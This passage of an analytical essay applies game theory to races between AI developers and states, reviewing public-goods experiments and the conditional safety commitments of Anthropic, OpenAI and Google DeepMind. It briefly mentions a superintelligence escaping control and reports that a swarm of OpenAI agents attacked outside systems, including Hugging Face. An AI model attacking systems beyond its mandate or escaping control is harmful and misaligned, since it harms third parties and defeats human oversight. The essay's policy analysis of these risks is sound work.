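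They also give an example in which a state does race. The United States believes that its superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese success and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds its own. Its payoffs are those of an assurance game, but it races because it has too little trust in China. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, or if the risk of war raised the total danger of its own project above 20 percent.

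Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe, and deploy their systems as if there were no risk.

In a simple example, two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning it safely. A company that cuts safety alone is sure to win the race. But if at least one company cuts safety, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which the prize is destroyed and each company loses a further *D*.

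| Each company's loss from a disaster (D) | Both careful (a) | Careful alone (b) | Cuts alone (c) | Both cut (d) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −2 | 7 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | 5 | −10 | −1 | −5.5 | Assurance game, trust threshold 43% |

If the rival cuts safety, a company gains 4.5 by cutting too. This holds however large *D* is, because the company's own restraint would not make the disaster any less likely. If the rival is careful, a company that cuts safety creates the whole danger itself, so it cuts only if *D* is below 40. When *D* is above 40, each company therefore does best by doing what its rival does.

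The result also depends on whether a second company cutting safety adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster were 20 percent when both cut safety, a *D* above 40 would make being careful the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no collective action problem.

The argument for an assurance game is weaker for companies than for states. Companies don't launch pre-emptive strikes on each other, so part of the danger Katzke and Futerman describe doesn't apply to them. Companies also bear only part of the harm from a disaster. If a disaster does 100 units of harm to the world per company, but each company can lose at most 20, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, though they would be in an assurance game if they bore the full harm.

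*Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are good evidence that both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. They are weaker evidence about what either would do with a chance to get ahead of a rival that had already paused, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone.

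### Reasons to doubt the race

All these models depend on how much a lead is worth. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company can gain customers, data and talent, patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware. But they also cite Markides and Geroski (2004) and Querbes and Frenken (2017), who argue that entering later is often better. A later company knows more about the market and the rules, and may be more flexible.

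Losing the race does less harm to a company that can catch up later. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to lower enmity, and halving the enmity turned the small cut from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. However, the studies of late entry predate the current competition in AI, and their average over many industries is weak evidence about an industry in which the leader may be able to use its own product to speed up its research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that delaying a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, but we can't infer from that risk how many customers would leave or how long they would stay away.

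Customers may also pay for safety, though in AI they often can't tell which company is careless. The 2026 report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Customers are therefore more likely to reward reliability they can notice in daily use than precautions against a rare catastrophe.

Without a finish line, a company that falls behind gets another chance, which should make a single loss less frightening. But companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, still race when the danger is low enough. Askell and colleagues cite research by Breitmoser and others in which races without a finish line tend to produce one dominant leader. That company would have room to be careful, but the prospect of becoming the leader may make the earlier stages more competitive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the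 Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

### What one would have to measure

In the example with a prize of 10, a company gains by cutting safety against a careful rival if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* > *V*/2

where *V* is the value of winning, *q* the chance that cutting safety causes a disaster, and *D* the company's own further loss if it does. With *V* = 10 and *q* = 10 percent, *D* has to be below 40. If *q* is only 2 percent, *D* can be as high as 240. People who agree about how terrible a disaster would be can therefore still disagree about the game, because they disagree about how likely one careless company is to cause it.

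The value of a lead is the easiest of these to study. Companies often release similar models a few weeks or months apart, so researchers could compare how many customers each gained or lost in the meantime and whether the lost customers came back. They would need to make the same comparison for talent and access to computing hardware. The most important measure is how much of the advantage remains after rivals catch up.

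The incentive to cut safety also depends on how long safety work takes. The inequality assumes that a company that cuts safety alone is certain to win. Suppose instead that safety work is so quick that skipping it raises the chance of winning only from 50 to 60 percent, and that the company risks a disaster only if it wins. With a prize of 10 and a 10 percent risk, cutting safety is then worthwhile only if *D* is below about 7. Companies could measure the time safety work takes by recording how long tests delay each release and how often the results lead to further work.

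*D* is harder to estimate, since no company has been through a disaster like the ones in these models. Limits on liability, insurance cover and a company's total value show how much of the harm to others it could be made to pay for. Accidents in other industries show how much business careful companies lose along with the careless one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which only the careless company loses its earnings in a disaster, whereas race models usually assume that every company loses alike. Real cases probably fall in between. The larger the share of the loss that falls on the company that cut safety, the less it gains by doing so, whatever its rivals do.

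## Conditional cooperation in repeated play and in experiments

A company that would gain by abstaining today may still cooperate as long as its rivals do. It may be concerned that a rival that sees it abstain could respond by abstaining too. Or its leaders may want to do their share when others do theirs, even if they expect no later dealings with them. Both are called conditional cooperation, but the first is a strategy that a purely self-interested company could follow, and the second is a preference. The two can look the same from outside. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, points out that far-sighted selfish people may benefit from behaving like generous ones.

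As a strategy in repeated play, conditional cooperation stops working when players expect too little future interaction to make cooperating worthwhile. A preference for cooperating when others do can lead people to cooperate even in a single round, but experimenters disagree about how common that preference is.

### The threat of retaliation

Two companies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1) repeatedly, with no known end. Each cooperates until the other abstains, then abstains in every later round. A company that keeps cooperating gets 3 per round. If it abstains, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so compared with cooperating, it gains 2 once and then loses 2 per round.

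Whether this is worth it depends on the weight *w* that the company gives the next round relative to the present one. A round two steps away has a weight of *w*², and so on. Taylor discounts the future in the same way. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. The weight must also account for the chance that there is no next round. If a company values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's and sees an 80 percent chance of still being in the market, its weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

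Steady cooperation is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) in total, and abstaining is worth *c* + *wd*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *d*)

In the example this is 2/4, or one half. If abstaining alone brought 9 instead of 5, the company would need a weight of at least three quarters. If joint abstention brought −3 instead of 1, a quarter would be enough, because the threat would be worse.

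The payoff *b* doesn't appear in the condition, because each company is sure that the other will start by cooperating. A company that isn't sure has to consider that its rival may abstain from the start. The table compares a conditional cooperator with a company that always abstains, and gives the payoffs as weighted averages per round.

| Weight on the next round | Both cooperate conditionally (a) | Conditional cooperator against a constant abstainer (b) | Constant abstainer against a conditional cooperator (c) | Both always abstain (d) | Trust threshold |
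|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1 | None, abstaining is dominant |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 6% |

Above one half, the choice between these two strategies is an assurance game, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison with the stag hunt. The strict definition therefore fits each round but not the companies' choice of how to play the whole game. A company that cares about the future needs little trust to start cooperating.

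Taylor calls this an internal solution because it doesn't change the players' options, preferences or beliefs. Unlike sanctions, which Taylor counts as external, it doesn't require anyone to organise a system of penalties first.

The threat of retaliation stops working when both companies know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both abstain in it. Since both can foresee this, neither has anything to lose by abstaining in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bicchieri (1990), in *Norms of Cooperation*, adds that the belief that a group is about to break up can justify abstaining even if the belief is unfounded. An AI company that expects someone to win the race for good next year is in much the same position.

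This reasoning may not hold if the players are slightly unsure of each other. If a player suspects that their opponent repays cooperation out of habit, the opponent gains by keeping up that impression, and both can cooperate until near the end of the game.

Bicchieri also considers players who can follow only simple rules over 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as here. Two players who use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last move, get 300 points each. Two players who always abstain get 100 each. When a copier meets an abstainer, the copier gets 99 and the abstainer 104. Copying therefore risks 1 point for a possible gain of 196, so it is the better choice if the chance that the other player is also a copier is above about 0.5 percent. Bicchieri gives 4.7 percent, but the lower figure follows from the payoffs in the article.

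More cautious players, who abstain first and then copy each other, do badly together. Each would repay cooperation, but neither offers it first, so they get 100 each.

### When a company misreads its rival

Permanent retaliation is a strong deterrent, but a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If two careful companies use it, and each round has a 5 percent chance that one wrongly concludes the other has abstained, their cooperation will last about 20 rounds on average.

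Tit for tat does less damage. After one mistake, the two companies take turns abstaining and average 2.5 per round instead of 3, until one of them chooses not to retaliate. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness because it can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust.

But milder retaliation also deters less. Against tit for tat, a company can abstain once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to cooperation. It gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is better for the company if it gives the next round less than two thirds of the weight it gives the current one. A company with a weight of 0.6 would therefore keep to an agreement backed by permanent retaliation but break one backed by tit for tat.

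Slow detection weakens either threat. If rivals take *k* rounds to notice and respond, permanent retaliation deters a company only if *w* to the power *k* is at least one half. When *w* is 0.8, the threat still deters with a delay of three rounds (0.51) but not with a delay of four (0.41).

### Larger groups and faster progress

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to further their common interests. Taylor doubts some of Olson's reasons but takes seriously the idea that conditional cooperation becomes harder as groups grow.

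The payoffs alone don't explain why. In the earlier example of five developers, safety work costs 4 and brings each developer 2. If all five cooperate until anyone abstains, an abstainer gets 8 once instead of 6 and then nothing, so a weight of one quarter is enough to deter it. With ten developers, an abstainer gets 18 once instead of 16, and a weight of one ninth is enough. The threat is stronger in the larger group because an abstainer loses 16 in each later round instead of 6.

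Carrying out the threat also hurts those who made it. If one of the five developers abstains, the other four still get 4 each if they keep cooperating, but nothing if they all stop, so they have good reason to tolerate one free rider. The free rider then gets 8 in every round, and each of the others would prefer to be the free rider.

Mistakes also become more frequent as the group grows. If each careful developer has a 5 percent chance of looking careless in each round, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with twenty. Taylor calls conditional cooperation "a very precarious business", partly because it requires information about what the others are doing, and suggests that a political leader could do the monitoring. According to Bicchieri, two players can signal to each other and test each other's intentions, while members of a large group see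 only the overall result. Bicchieri expects people to abstain from cooperating where they are anonymous, as firms in a competitive industry are. The few leading AI developers know one another by name, which puts them closer to the two-player case.

Fast progress works against conditional cooperation because it can make the race resemble a single round, as Askell and colleagues warned. Suppose a company values the next round at 95 percent of this one but sees a 50 percent chance that somebody will win for good before then. The next round then has a weight of 0.475, just too low for the threat of retaliation to work. Rapid progress can have the same effect without ending the race if companies get through several rounds' worth of development before their rivals can respond.

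### Doing one's share

People might cooperate in a single round because they think they ought to. In his work on collective action, Elster describes two norms of this kind. Under "everyday Kantianism", people should cooperate if it would be better for everyone to cooperate than for nobody to. Under the norm of fairness, they should cooperate if enough others do, so that they don't take advantage of those who cooperate.

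Only the norm of fairness depends on what others do, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Suppose a company's leaders dislike exploiting a careful rival as much as losing 3 points. Then *c* falls from 5 to 2, and the company is in an assurance game with a trust threshold of one half. Everyday Kantians would feel the same loss whenever they did not cooperate, so *d* would fall too, from 1 to −2. They would cooperate whatever their rival did, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −2.

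Elster doubts that the conditional norm is fully moral. The norm obliges people to give to a charity that already has plenty of donors and excuses them when few others give and a donation would do the most good. A utilitarian norm would often require the opposite. In the earlier threshold game, where three of five developers must do safety work before anyone benefits, a utilitarian would join if exactly two others were doing it. Someone following the fairness norm might also join as the fourth or fifth, even though the extra work would achieve nothing.

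Elster calls conditional cooperation a "quasi-moral" norm. People follow it even when nobody is watching them, but they have to be able to see what others do. If a city asks households to save water and nobody can see anyone else's consumption, the norm can't work. Bogotá, under its mayor Antanas Mockus, made conditional cooperation possible by regularly announcing total consumption on television. Residents still couldn't tell which of their neighbours were wasting water, but they knew whether most people were doing their part.

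A few people who cooperate unconditionally can set off a much larger movement. In Elster's example, they make up 10 percent of a population. Another 5 percent join once they see 10 percent cooperating, then those who need to see 15 percent join, and so on. Elster cites the crowds in Leipzig that grew from week to week before the fall of the Berlin Wall. But a single gap in the thresholds can stop the process. If one of five developers always cooperates and the others will join after one, two, three and four have done so, all five end up cooperating. If the most willing of those four needs to see two others cooperate instead of one, the first developer is the only one who cooperates.

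### What people do in the laboratory

To test whether people have such a preference, experimenters have to rule out the strategy. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) did so in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by having 44 students at the University of Zurich play anonymously and only once.

The students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member of the group. A student who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6, while the group gained. Each student got 32 if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed anything. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything got 44. In money terms, the game meets the strict definition.

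Each student chose a single contribution and filled in a table with 21 entries, one for each average amount that the other three might contribute. The experimenters drew one member of each group at random and used that student's table and the single contributions of the other three. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money, and a selfish student should have written zero in all 21.

Thirteen of the 44 students gave nothing, however much the others gave. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less. Fischbacher and Gächter found similar shares among 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009).

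| Type of player | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 students | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Never gives anything | 30% | 23% |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combines 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants in total. These studies had sorted people into types by inconsistent criteria, so the paper applies the same refined criteria to all of them. The original findings largely held up. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount above the minimum whatever others did. Everyday Kantians seem to be rare, at least in this game, so there may be few people to start a movement of the kind Elster describes.

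When people play such games repeatedly, contributions usually fall. The 140 students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and reported what they expected the others to give. On average, they gave about 8 tokens in the first round and roughly 0.6 fewer in each round after that.

Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to work out why contributions fell. If everyone had given exactly what they expected the others to give, contributions would have stayed at about 8 tokens. When the simulated students followed the preferences stated in their tables, contributions fell much as they did in the experiment. They also fell when every student was replaced with an average one, who gave about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave on average. If such students expect the others to repeat their last contribution, their own contributions go from 8 tokens to 4.4, then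 2.8, then 2.1. Real contributions fell more slowly, because people only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen.

Free riders sped up the decline in cooperation but weren't necessary for it. A group in which everyone wants to cooperate, but each slightly less than the others, can end up with very little cooperation.

Punishment can reverse the decline in contributions. Elster reports that when participants can pay to reduce the earnings of others, contributions are high and rise over time, even though no two participants meet more than once. Such punishment differs from retaliating by no longer contributing, which also hurts the people who did their share.

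Threats can backfire, however. In another experiment that Elster describes, an investor could send up to 10 units of money to a trustee, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the investor asked for. Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened the fine, and the most when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to.

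### Whether the participants understood the game

Some of the apparent cooperation may come from misunderstanding. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and found the same types of player as when people play with each other. Fairness can't easily explain why anyone would match a computer's contributions.

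*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that using the table to elicit choices can make confusion look like a preference. For example, a participant who isn't sure what to do could take 21 questions about other people's contributions as a hint that the answers should differ.

Confusion could also explain the decline over time, if people gradually learn that contributing costs them money. Most experiments show participants both what the others gave and what they earned, so it is hard to tell disappointment in others from learning. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information among 616 Swiss participants and attributed most of the decline to learning from earnings.

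However, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This information made no significant difference to their tables, contributions or expectations. If most cooperation were a mistake, explaining the mistake should have reduced it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let participants start only after they had answered a set of questions correctly. The researchers measured misunderstanding by asking how much a person should contribute to earn the most if the others had put in 30. By this measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other still misunderstood the game.

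Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. They pointed out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment wrongly answered a more general question from the 2016 study, which asked whether the contribution that earns the most depends on what others contribute. It doesn't, since contributing nothing always earns the most. Participants also gave more when computers gave more, even after all the instruction. In a much larger study of 2,042 participants by Fosgaard and others, about 40 percent misunderstood a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues asked, although they too had passed a quiz.

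Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that better instructions had removed the confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it doesn't establish how much confusion there was in the earlier ones.

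The general question seems more relevant here. A person can work out that giving nothing is best when the others have given 30 and still believe that the best amount depends on what the others give, perhaps because the person imagines that they will respond. Someone with that belief could fill in the table like a conditional cooperator without caring about fairness. Asking people whether they understood is less informative, because confused people may not know they are confused. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent said they hadn't fully understood the task.

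Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, tried to measure the causes of conditional cooperation by varying where the others' contributions came from and what participants knew about them. They attribute at least 40 percent of it to leftover factors such as confusion. Most of the rest comes from a dislike of unequal outcomes, some from conformity and very little from a wish to repay others. The estimates assume that these effects add up. Even so, they suggest that the preference is real but weaker than it appeared in the original tables.

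### From students to companies

The students decided alone, anonymously and for small sums, while AI companies make large decisions under their own names and will meet the same rivals again. The experiments deliberately excluded repeated dealings and reputation, which a company following the strategy relies on. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well fear of retaliation would work among companies.

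The experiments are also weak evidence that companies have the preference. Company leaders mostly spend other people's money, and investors may not accept fairness to a competitor as a reason to give up revenue. Companies can also pay experts to work out their interests, so cooperation that comes from confusion should be less common among them than among students. But researchers may leave a company that cuts its safety work while its rivals keep theirs up. In that case the staff's sense of fairness lowers *c*, even if the investors don't share it.

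Investors also affect how much the future counts. If a company's leaders value next year at 90 percent of this year, but there is a 50 percent chance that the company will fail to raise more money and drop out of the race, its weight on next year is 0.45. In the running example, that is too low to sustain cooperation, so even patient leaders would abstain.

Both kinds of conditional cooperation are harder to sustain if companies can't see each other's safety work. Rivals notice a new product at once, but they may never learn which tests the developer skipped, so retaliation may come too late or hit the wrong company. Companies that prefer to cooperate when others do need less detail. As with water in Bogotá, a reliable figure for the whole industry could reassure them that most of the others were doing their share, though they couldn't tell from it whom to punish.

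Companies' mistaken beliefs about each other can reduce safety spending as much as selfishness does. Suppose two companies want to match each other's safety spending exactly, but each underestimates the other's by 10 percent. After ten rounds, both spend only 35 percent of what they started with. The result is the same if they know each other's spending exactly but each wants to spend 10 percent less than the other, like the students who gave a little less than the others.

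The closest evidence about actual firms comes from industries that have tried to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. If so, its members' cooperation doesn't depend only on their willingness to match one another. However, comparing two programmes can't establish the cause. Nuclear operators also aren't racing to be first with a new product, so they gain less than an AI company might by cutting corners while others are careful.

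## Developers' commitments that depend on their rivals

AI developers have published promises about how careful they will be, and some of these promises depend on what their rivals do. These conditional promises are the best written evidence on whether developers think everyone would gain if all developers held back, and whether any of them would hold back alone.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

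The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, could become a race that left too little time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

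The promise covers only careful rivals. OpenAI is free to keep racing against a careless project that is about to win, and presumably OpenAI would judge whether a rival is careful.

Whether OpenAI would gain by keeping the promise depends on how much it values a rival's success relative to its own. Suppose the rival's AI is 95 percent likely to be safe if OpenAI helps. If they race instead, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI is only 80 percent likely to be safe. Count OpenAI's own success as 1. If OpenAI values a rival's success at 0.9, helping is worth 0.86 and racing 0.76. If it values a rival's success at 0.5, helping is worth 0.48 and racing 0.60. Helping is the better choice when OpenAI values a rival's success at more than about 73 percent of its own.

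OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

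### The three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic's has changed the most. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed since the first version to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

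Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, it attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Regardless of what its rivals do, it plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

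An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
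- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

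OpenAI's clause covers the opposite situation, in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements in that case. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI presented the clause as one of the 2025 changes to the framework, whose first version dates from December 2023.

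In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether they did. Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework in September 2025 and added a new set of capability levels in version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The company applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

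| Developer and framework | Promise that doesn't mention rivals | Term that depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Keep existing weapons protections and publish regular risk reports | Delay if clearly ahead, or if needed to match rivals that are all careful |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Slow or stop work on systems it can't safeguard well enough | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
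| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level | In the February 2025 version, adoption might depend on other developers |

Meta and xAI have made weaker promises in a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signers promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. These promises don't depend on what rivals do, but they don't require anyone to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court.

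### Which game the terms describe

Anthropic's terms fit the assurance game. The company promises to be careful if its competitors are, as a company would if *a* were higher than *c*. It also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore ranks *b* below *d*. OpenAI's clause fits less closely because it permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to.

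Anthropic's argument is about the risk to society. It supports the claim that restraint by all developers would be better for the world, but it is only indirect evidence that each company would prefer it. A company might agree that everyone would be safer and still care more about its chance of winning.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma could also publish these terms, because a promise to be careful if all its rivals are careful doesn't require it to do anything as long as one rival is careless.

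### Precaution or permission

Defenders of the conditional approach hold that one developer's restraint achieves little and lets less careful developers take the lead. Some also deny that voluntary pauses were ever the aim. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of Anthropic's change replies that earlier writing on "if-then" commitments, which tie safeguards to capabilities, treated them as a route to regulation and generally mentioned escape clauses.

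The defenders can also argue that the threat of retaliation makes a conditional promise a better deterrent to carelessness than an unconditional one. A company can keep exploiting a rival that stays careful no matter what, but not one whose restraint is conditional. OpenAI's version would be a weak deterrent, though, because OpenAI would take time to confirm that a rival had become careless and would still keep stronger safeguards than that rival.

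Critics object that each developer can treat another's lapse as permission for its own. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

The strength of this objection depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two careless developers then create a 19 percent risk, and five create a 41 percent risk. The second adds 9 percentage points, while the fifth adds 6.6. So the more developers have lapsed, the easier it is for the next one to argue that its own lapse hardly matters.

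The defenders have a better case on misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second model that is no more capable, so a developer that keeps its safeguards may prevent very little harm. Loss of control is different because each developer could lose control of its own system. A clause that relaxed safeguards against misuse but not loss of control would answer much of the criticism.

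Anthropic has made it somewhat harder for itself to avoid its commitments by arguing that its models add little to a risk that others already create. If it relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The public can therefore see the argument, but Anthropic's own governance bodies still decide whether it is good enough.

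In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also gives a reason to think that one careful company can influence the rest. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This raises *b*, the payoff from being careful alone. Amodei concedes that the approach works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

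In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race both towards better practices and towards superintelligence. He also worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

### How conditional clauses lead to restraint or laxity

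In the earlier assurance game (a = 4, b = 0, c = 3, d = 2), the trust threshold is two thirds. Suppose two companies each think the other is 60 percent likely to be careful, and neither has firm evidence.

If both developers have adopted a rule like OpenAI's, each keeps its safeguards until it confirms that the other has lapsed. Neither can confirm a lapse, so both stay careful and get 4. If both have adopted a rule like Anthropic's second promise, each has to be careful only when strong evidence shows that the other is. Neither has such evidence, so each acts on its 60 percent estimate, and both are careless and get 2. The payoffs and beliefs are the same, but the outcomes differ because the rules set different burdens of proof.

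Both rules become less effective as the number of rivals grows. In the earlier case of four rivals, each 90 percent likely to be careful, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one lapses, and one lapse is enough to trigger a rule like OpenAI's. Anthropic's second promise depends on all the relevant competitors being careful. If "strong evidence" meant 90 percent confidence that all four were, Anthropic would need to be about 97 percent sure of each.

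A rule like OpenAI's can also spread weaker safeguards once a rival's lapse is confirmed. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival did, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. The requirement to remain more protective than the careless rival limits how much each can relax, but it allows very weak safeguards if that rival has hardly any.

A clause also builds less trust if rivals expect the company to change it. Suppose a company is now committed to being careful, but its rival sees a 40 percent chance that it will revise the policy and then abstain. The rival therefore puts the chance that the company will cooperate at 60 percent, just too low for the rival to cooperate itself. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite, mostly in ways it described as clarifications or procedural changes. It has to publish each revision by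 the day it takes effect, which may leave competitors no time to react.

### What company leaders say about slowing down

Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments.

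Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step on its own but wrote that the second needs coordination across the industry. With coordination, he argued, developers could take time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This comes close to stating both clauses of the definition, since he expects general restraint to be better and restraint by a single developer to put it at a commercial disadvantage.

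Other leaders responded quickly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Such statements have since led to an antitrust suit.

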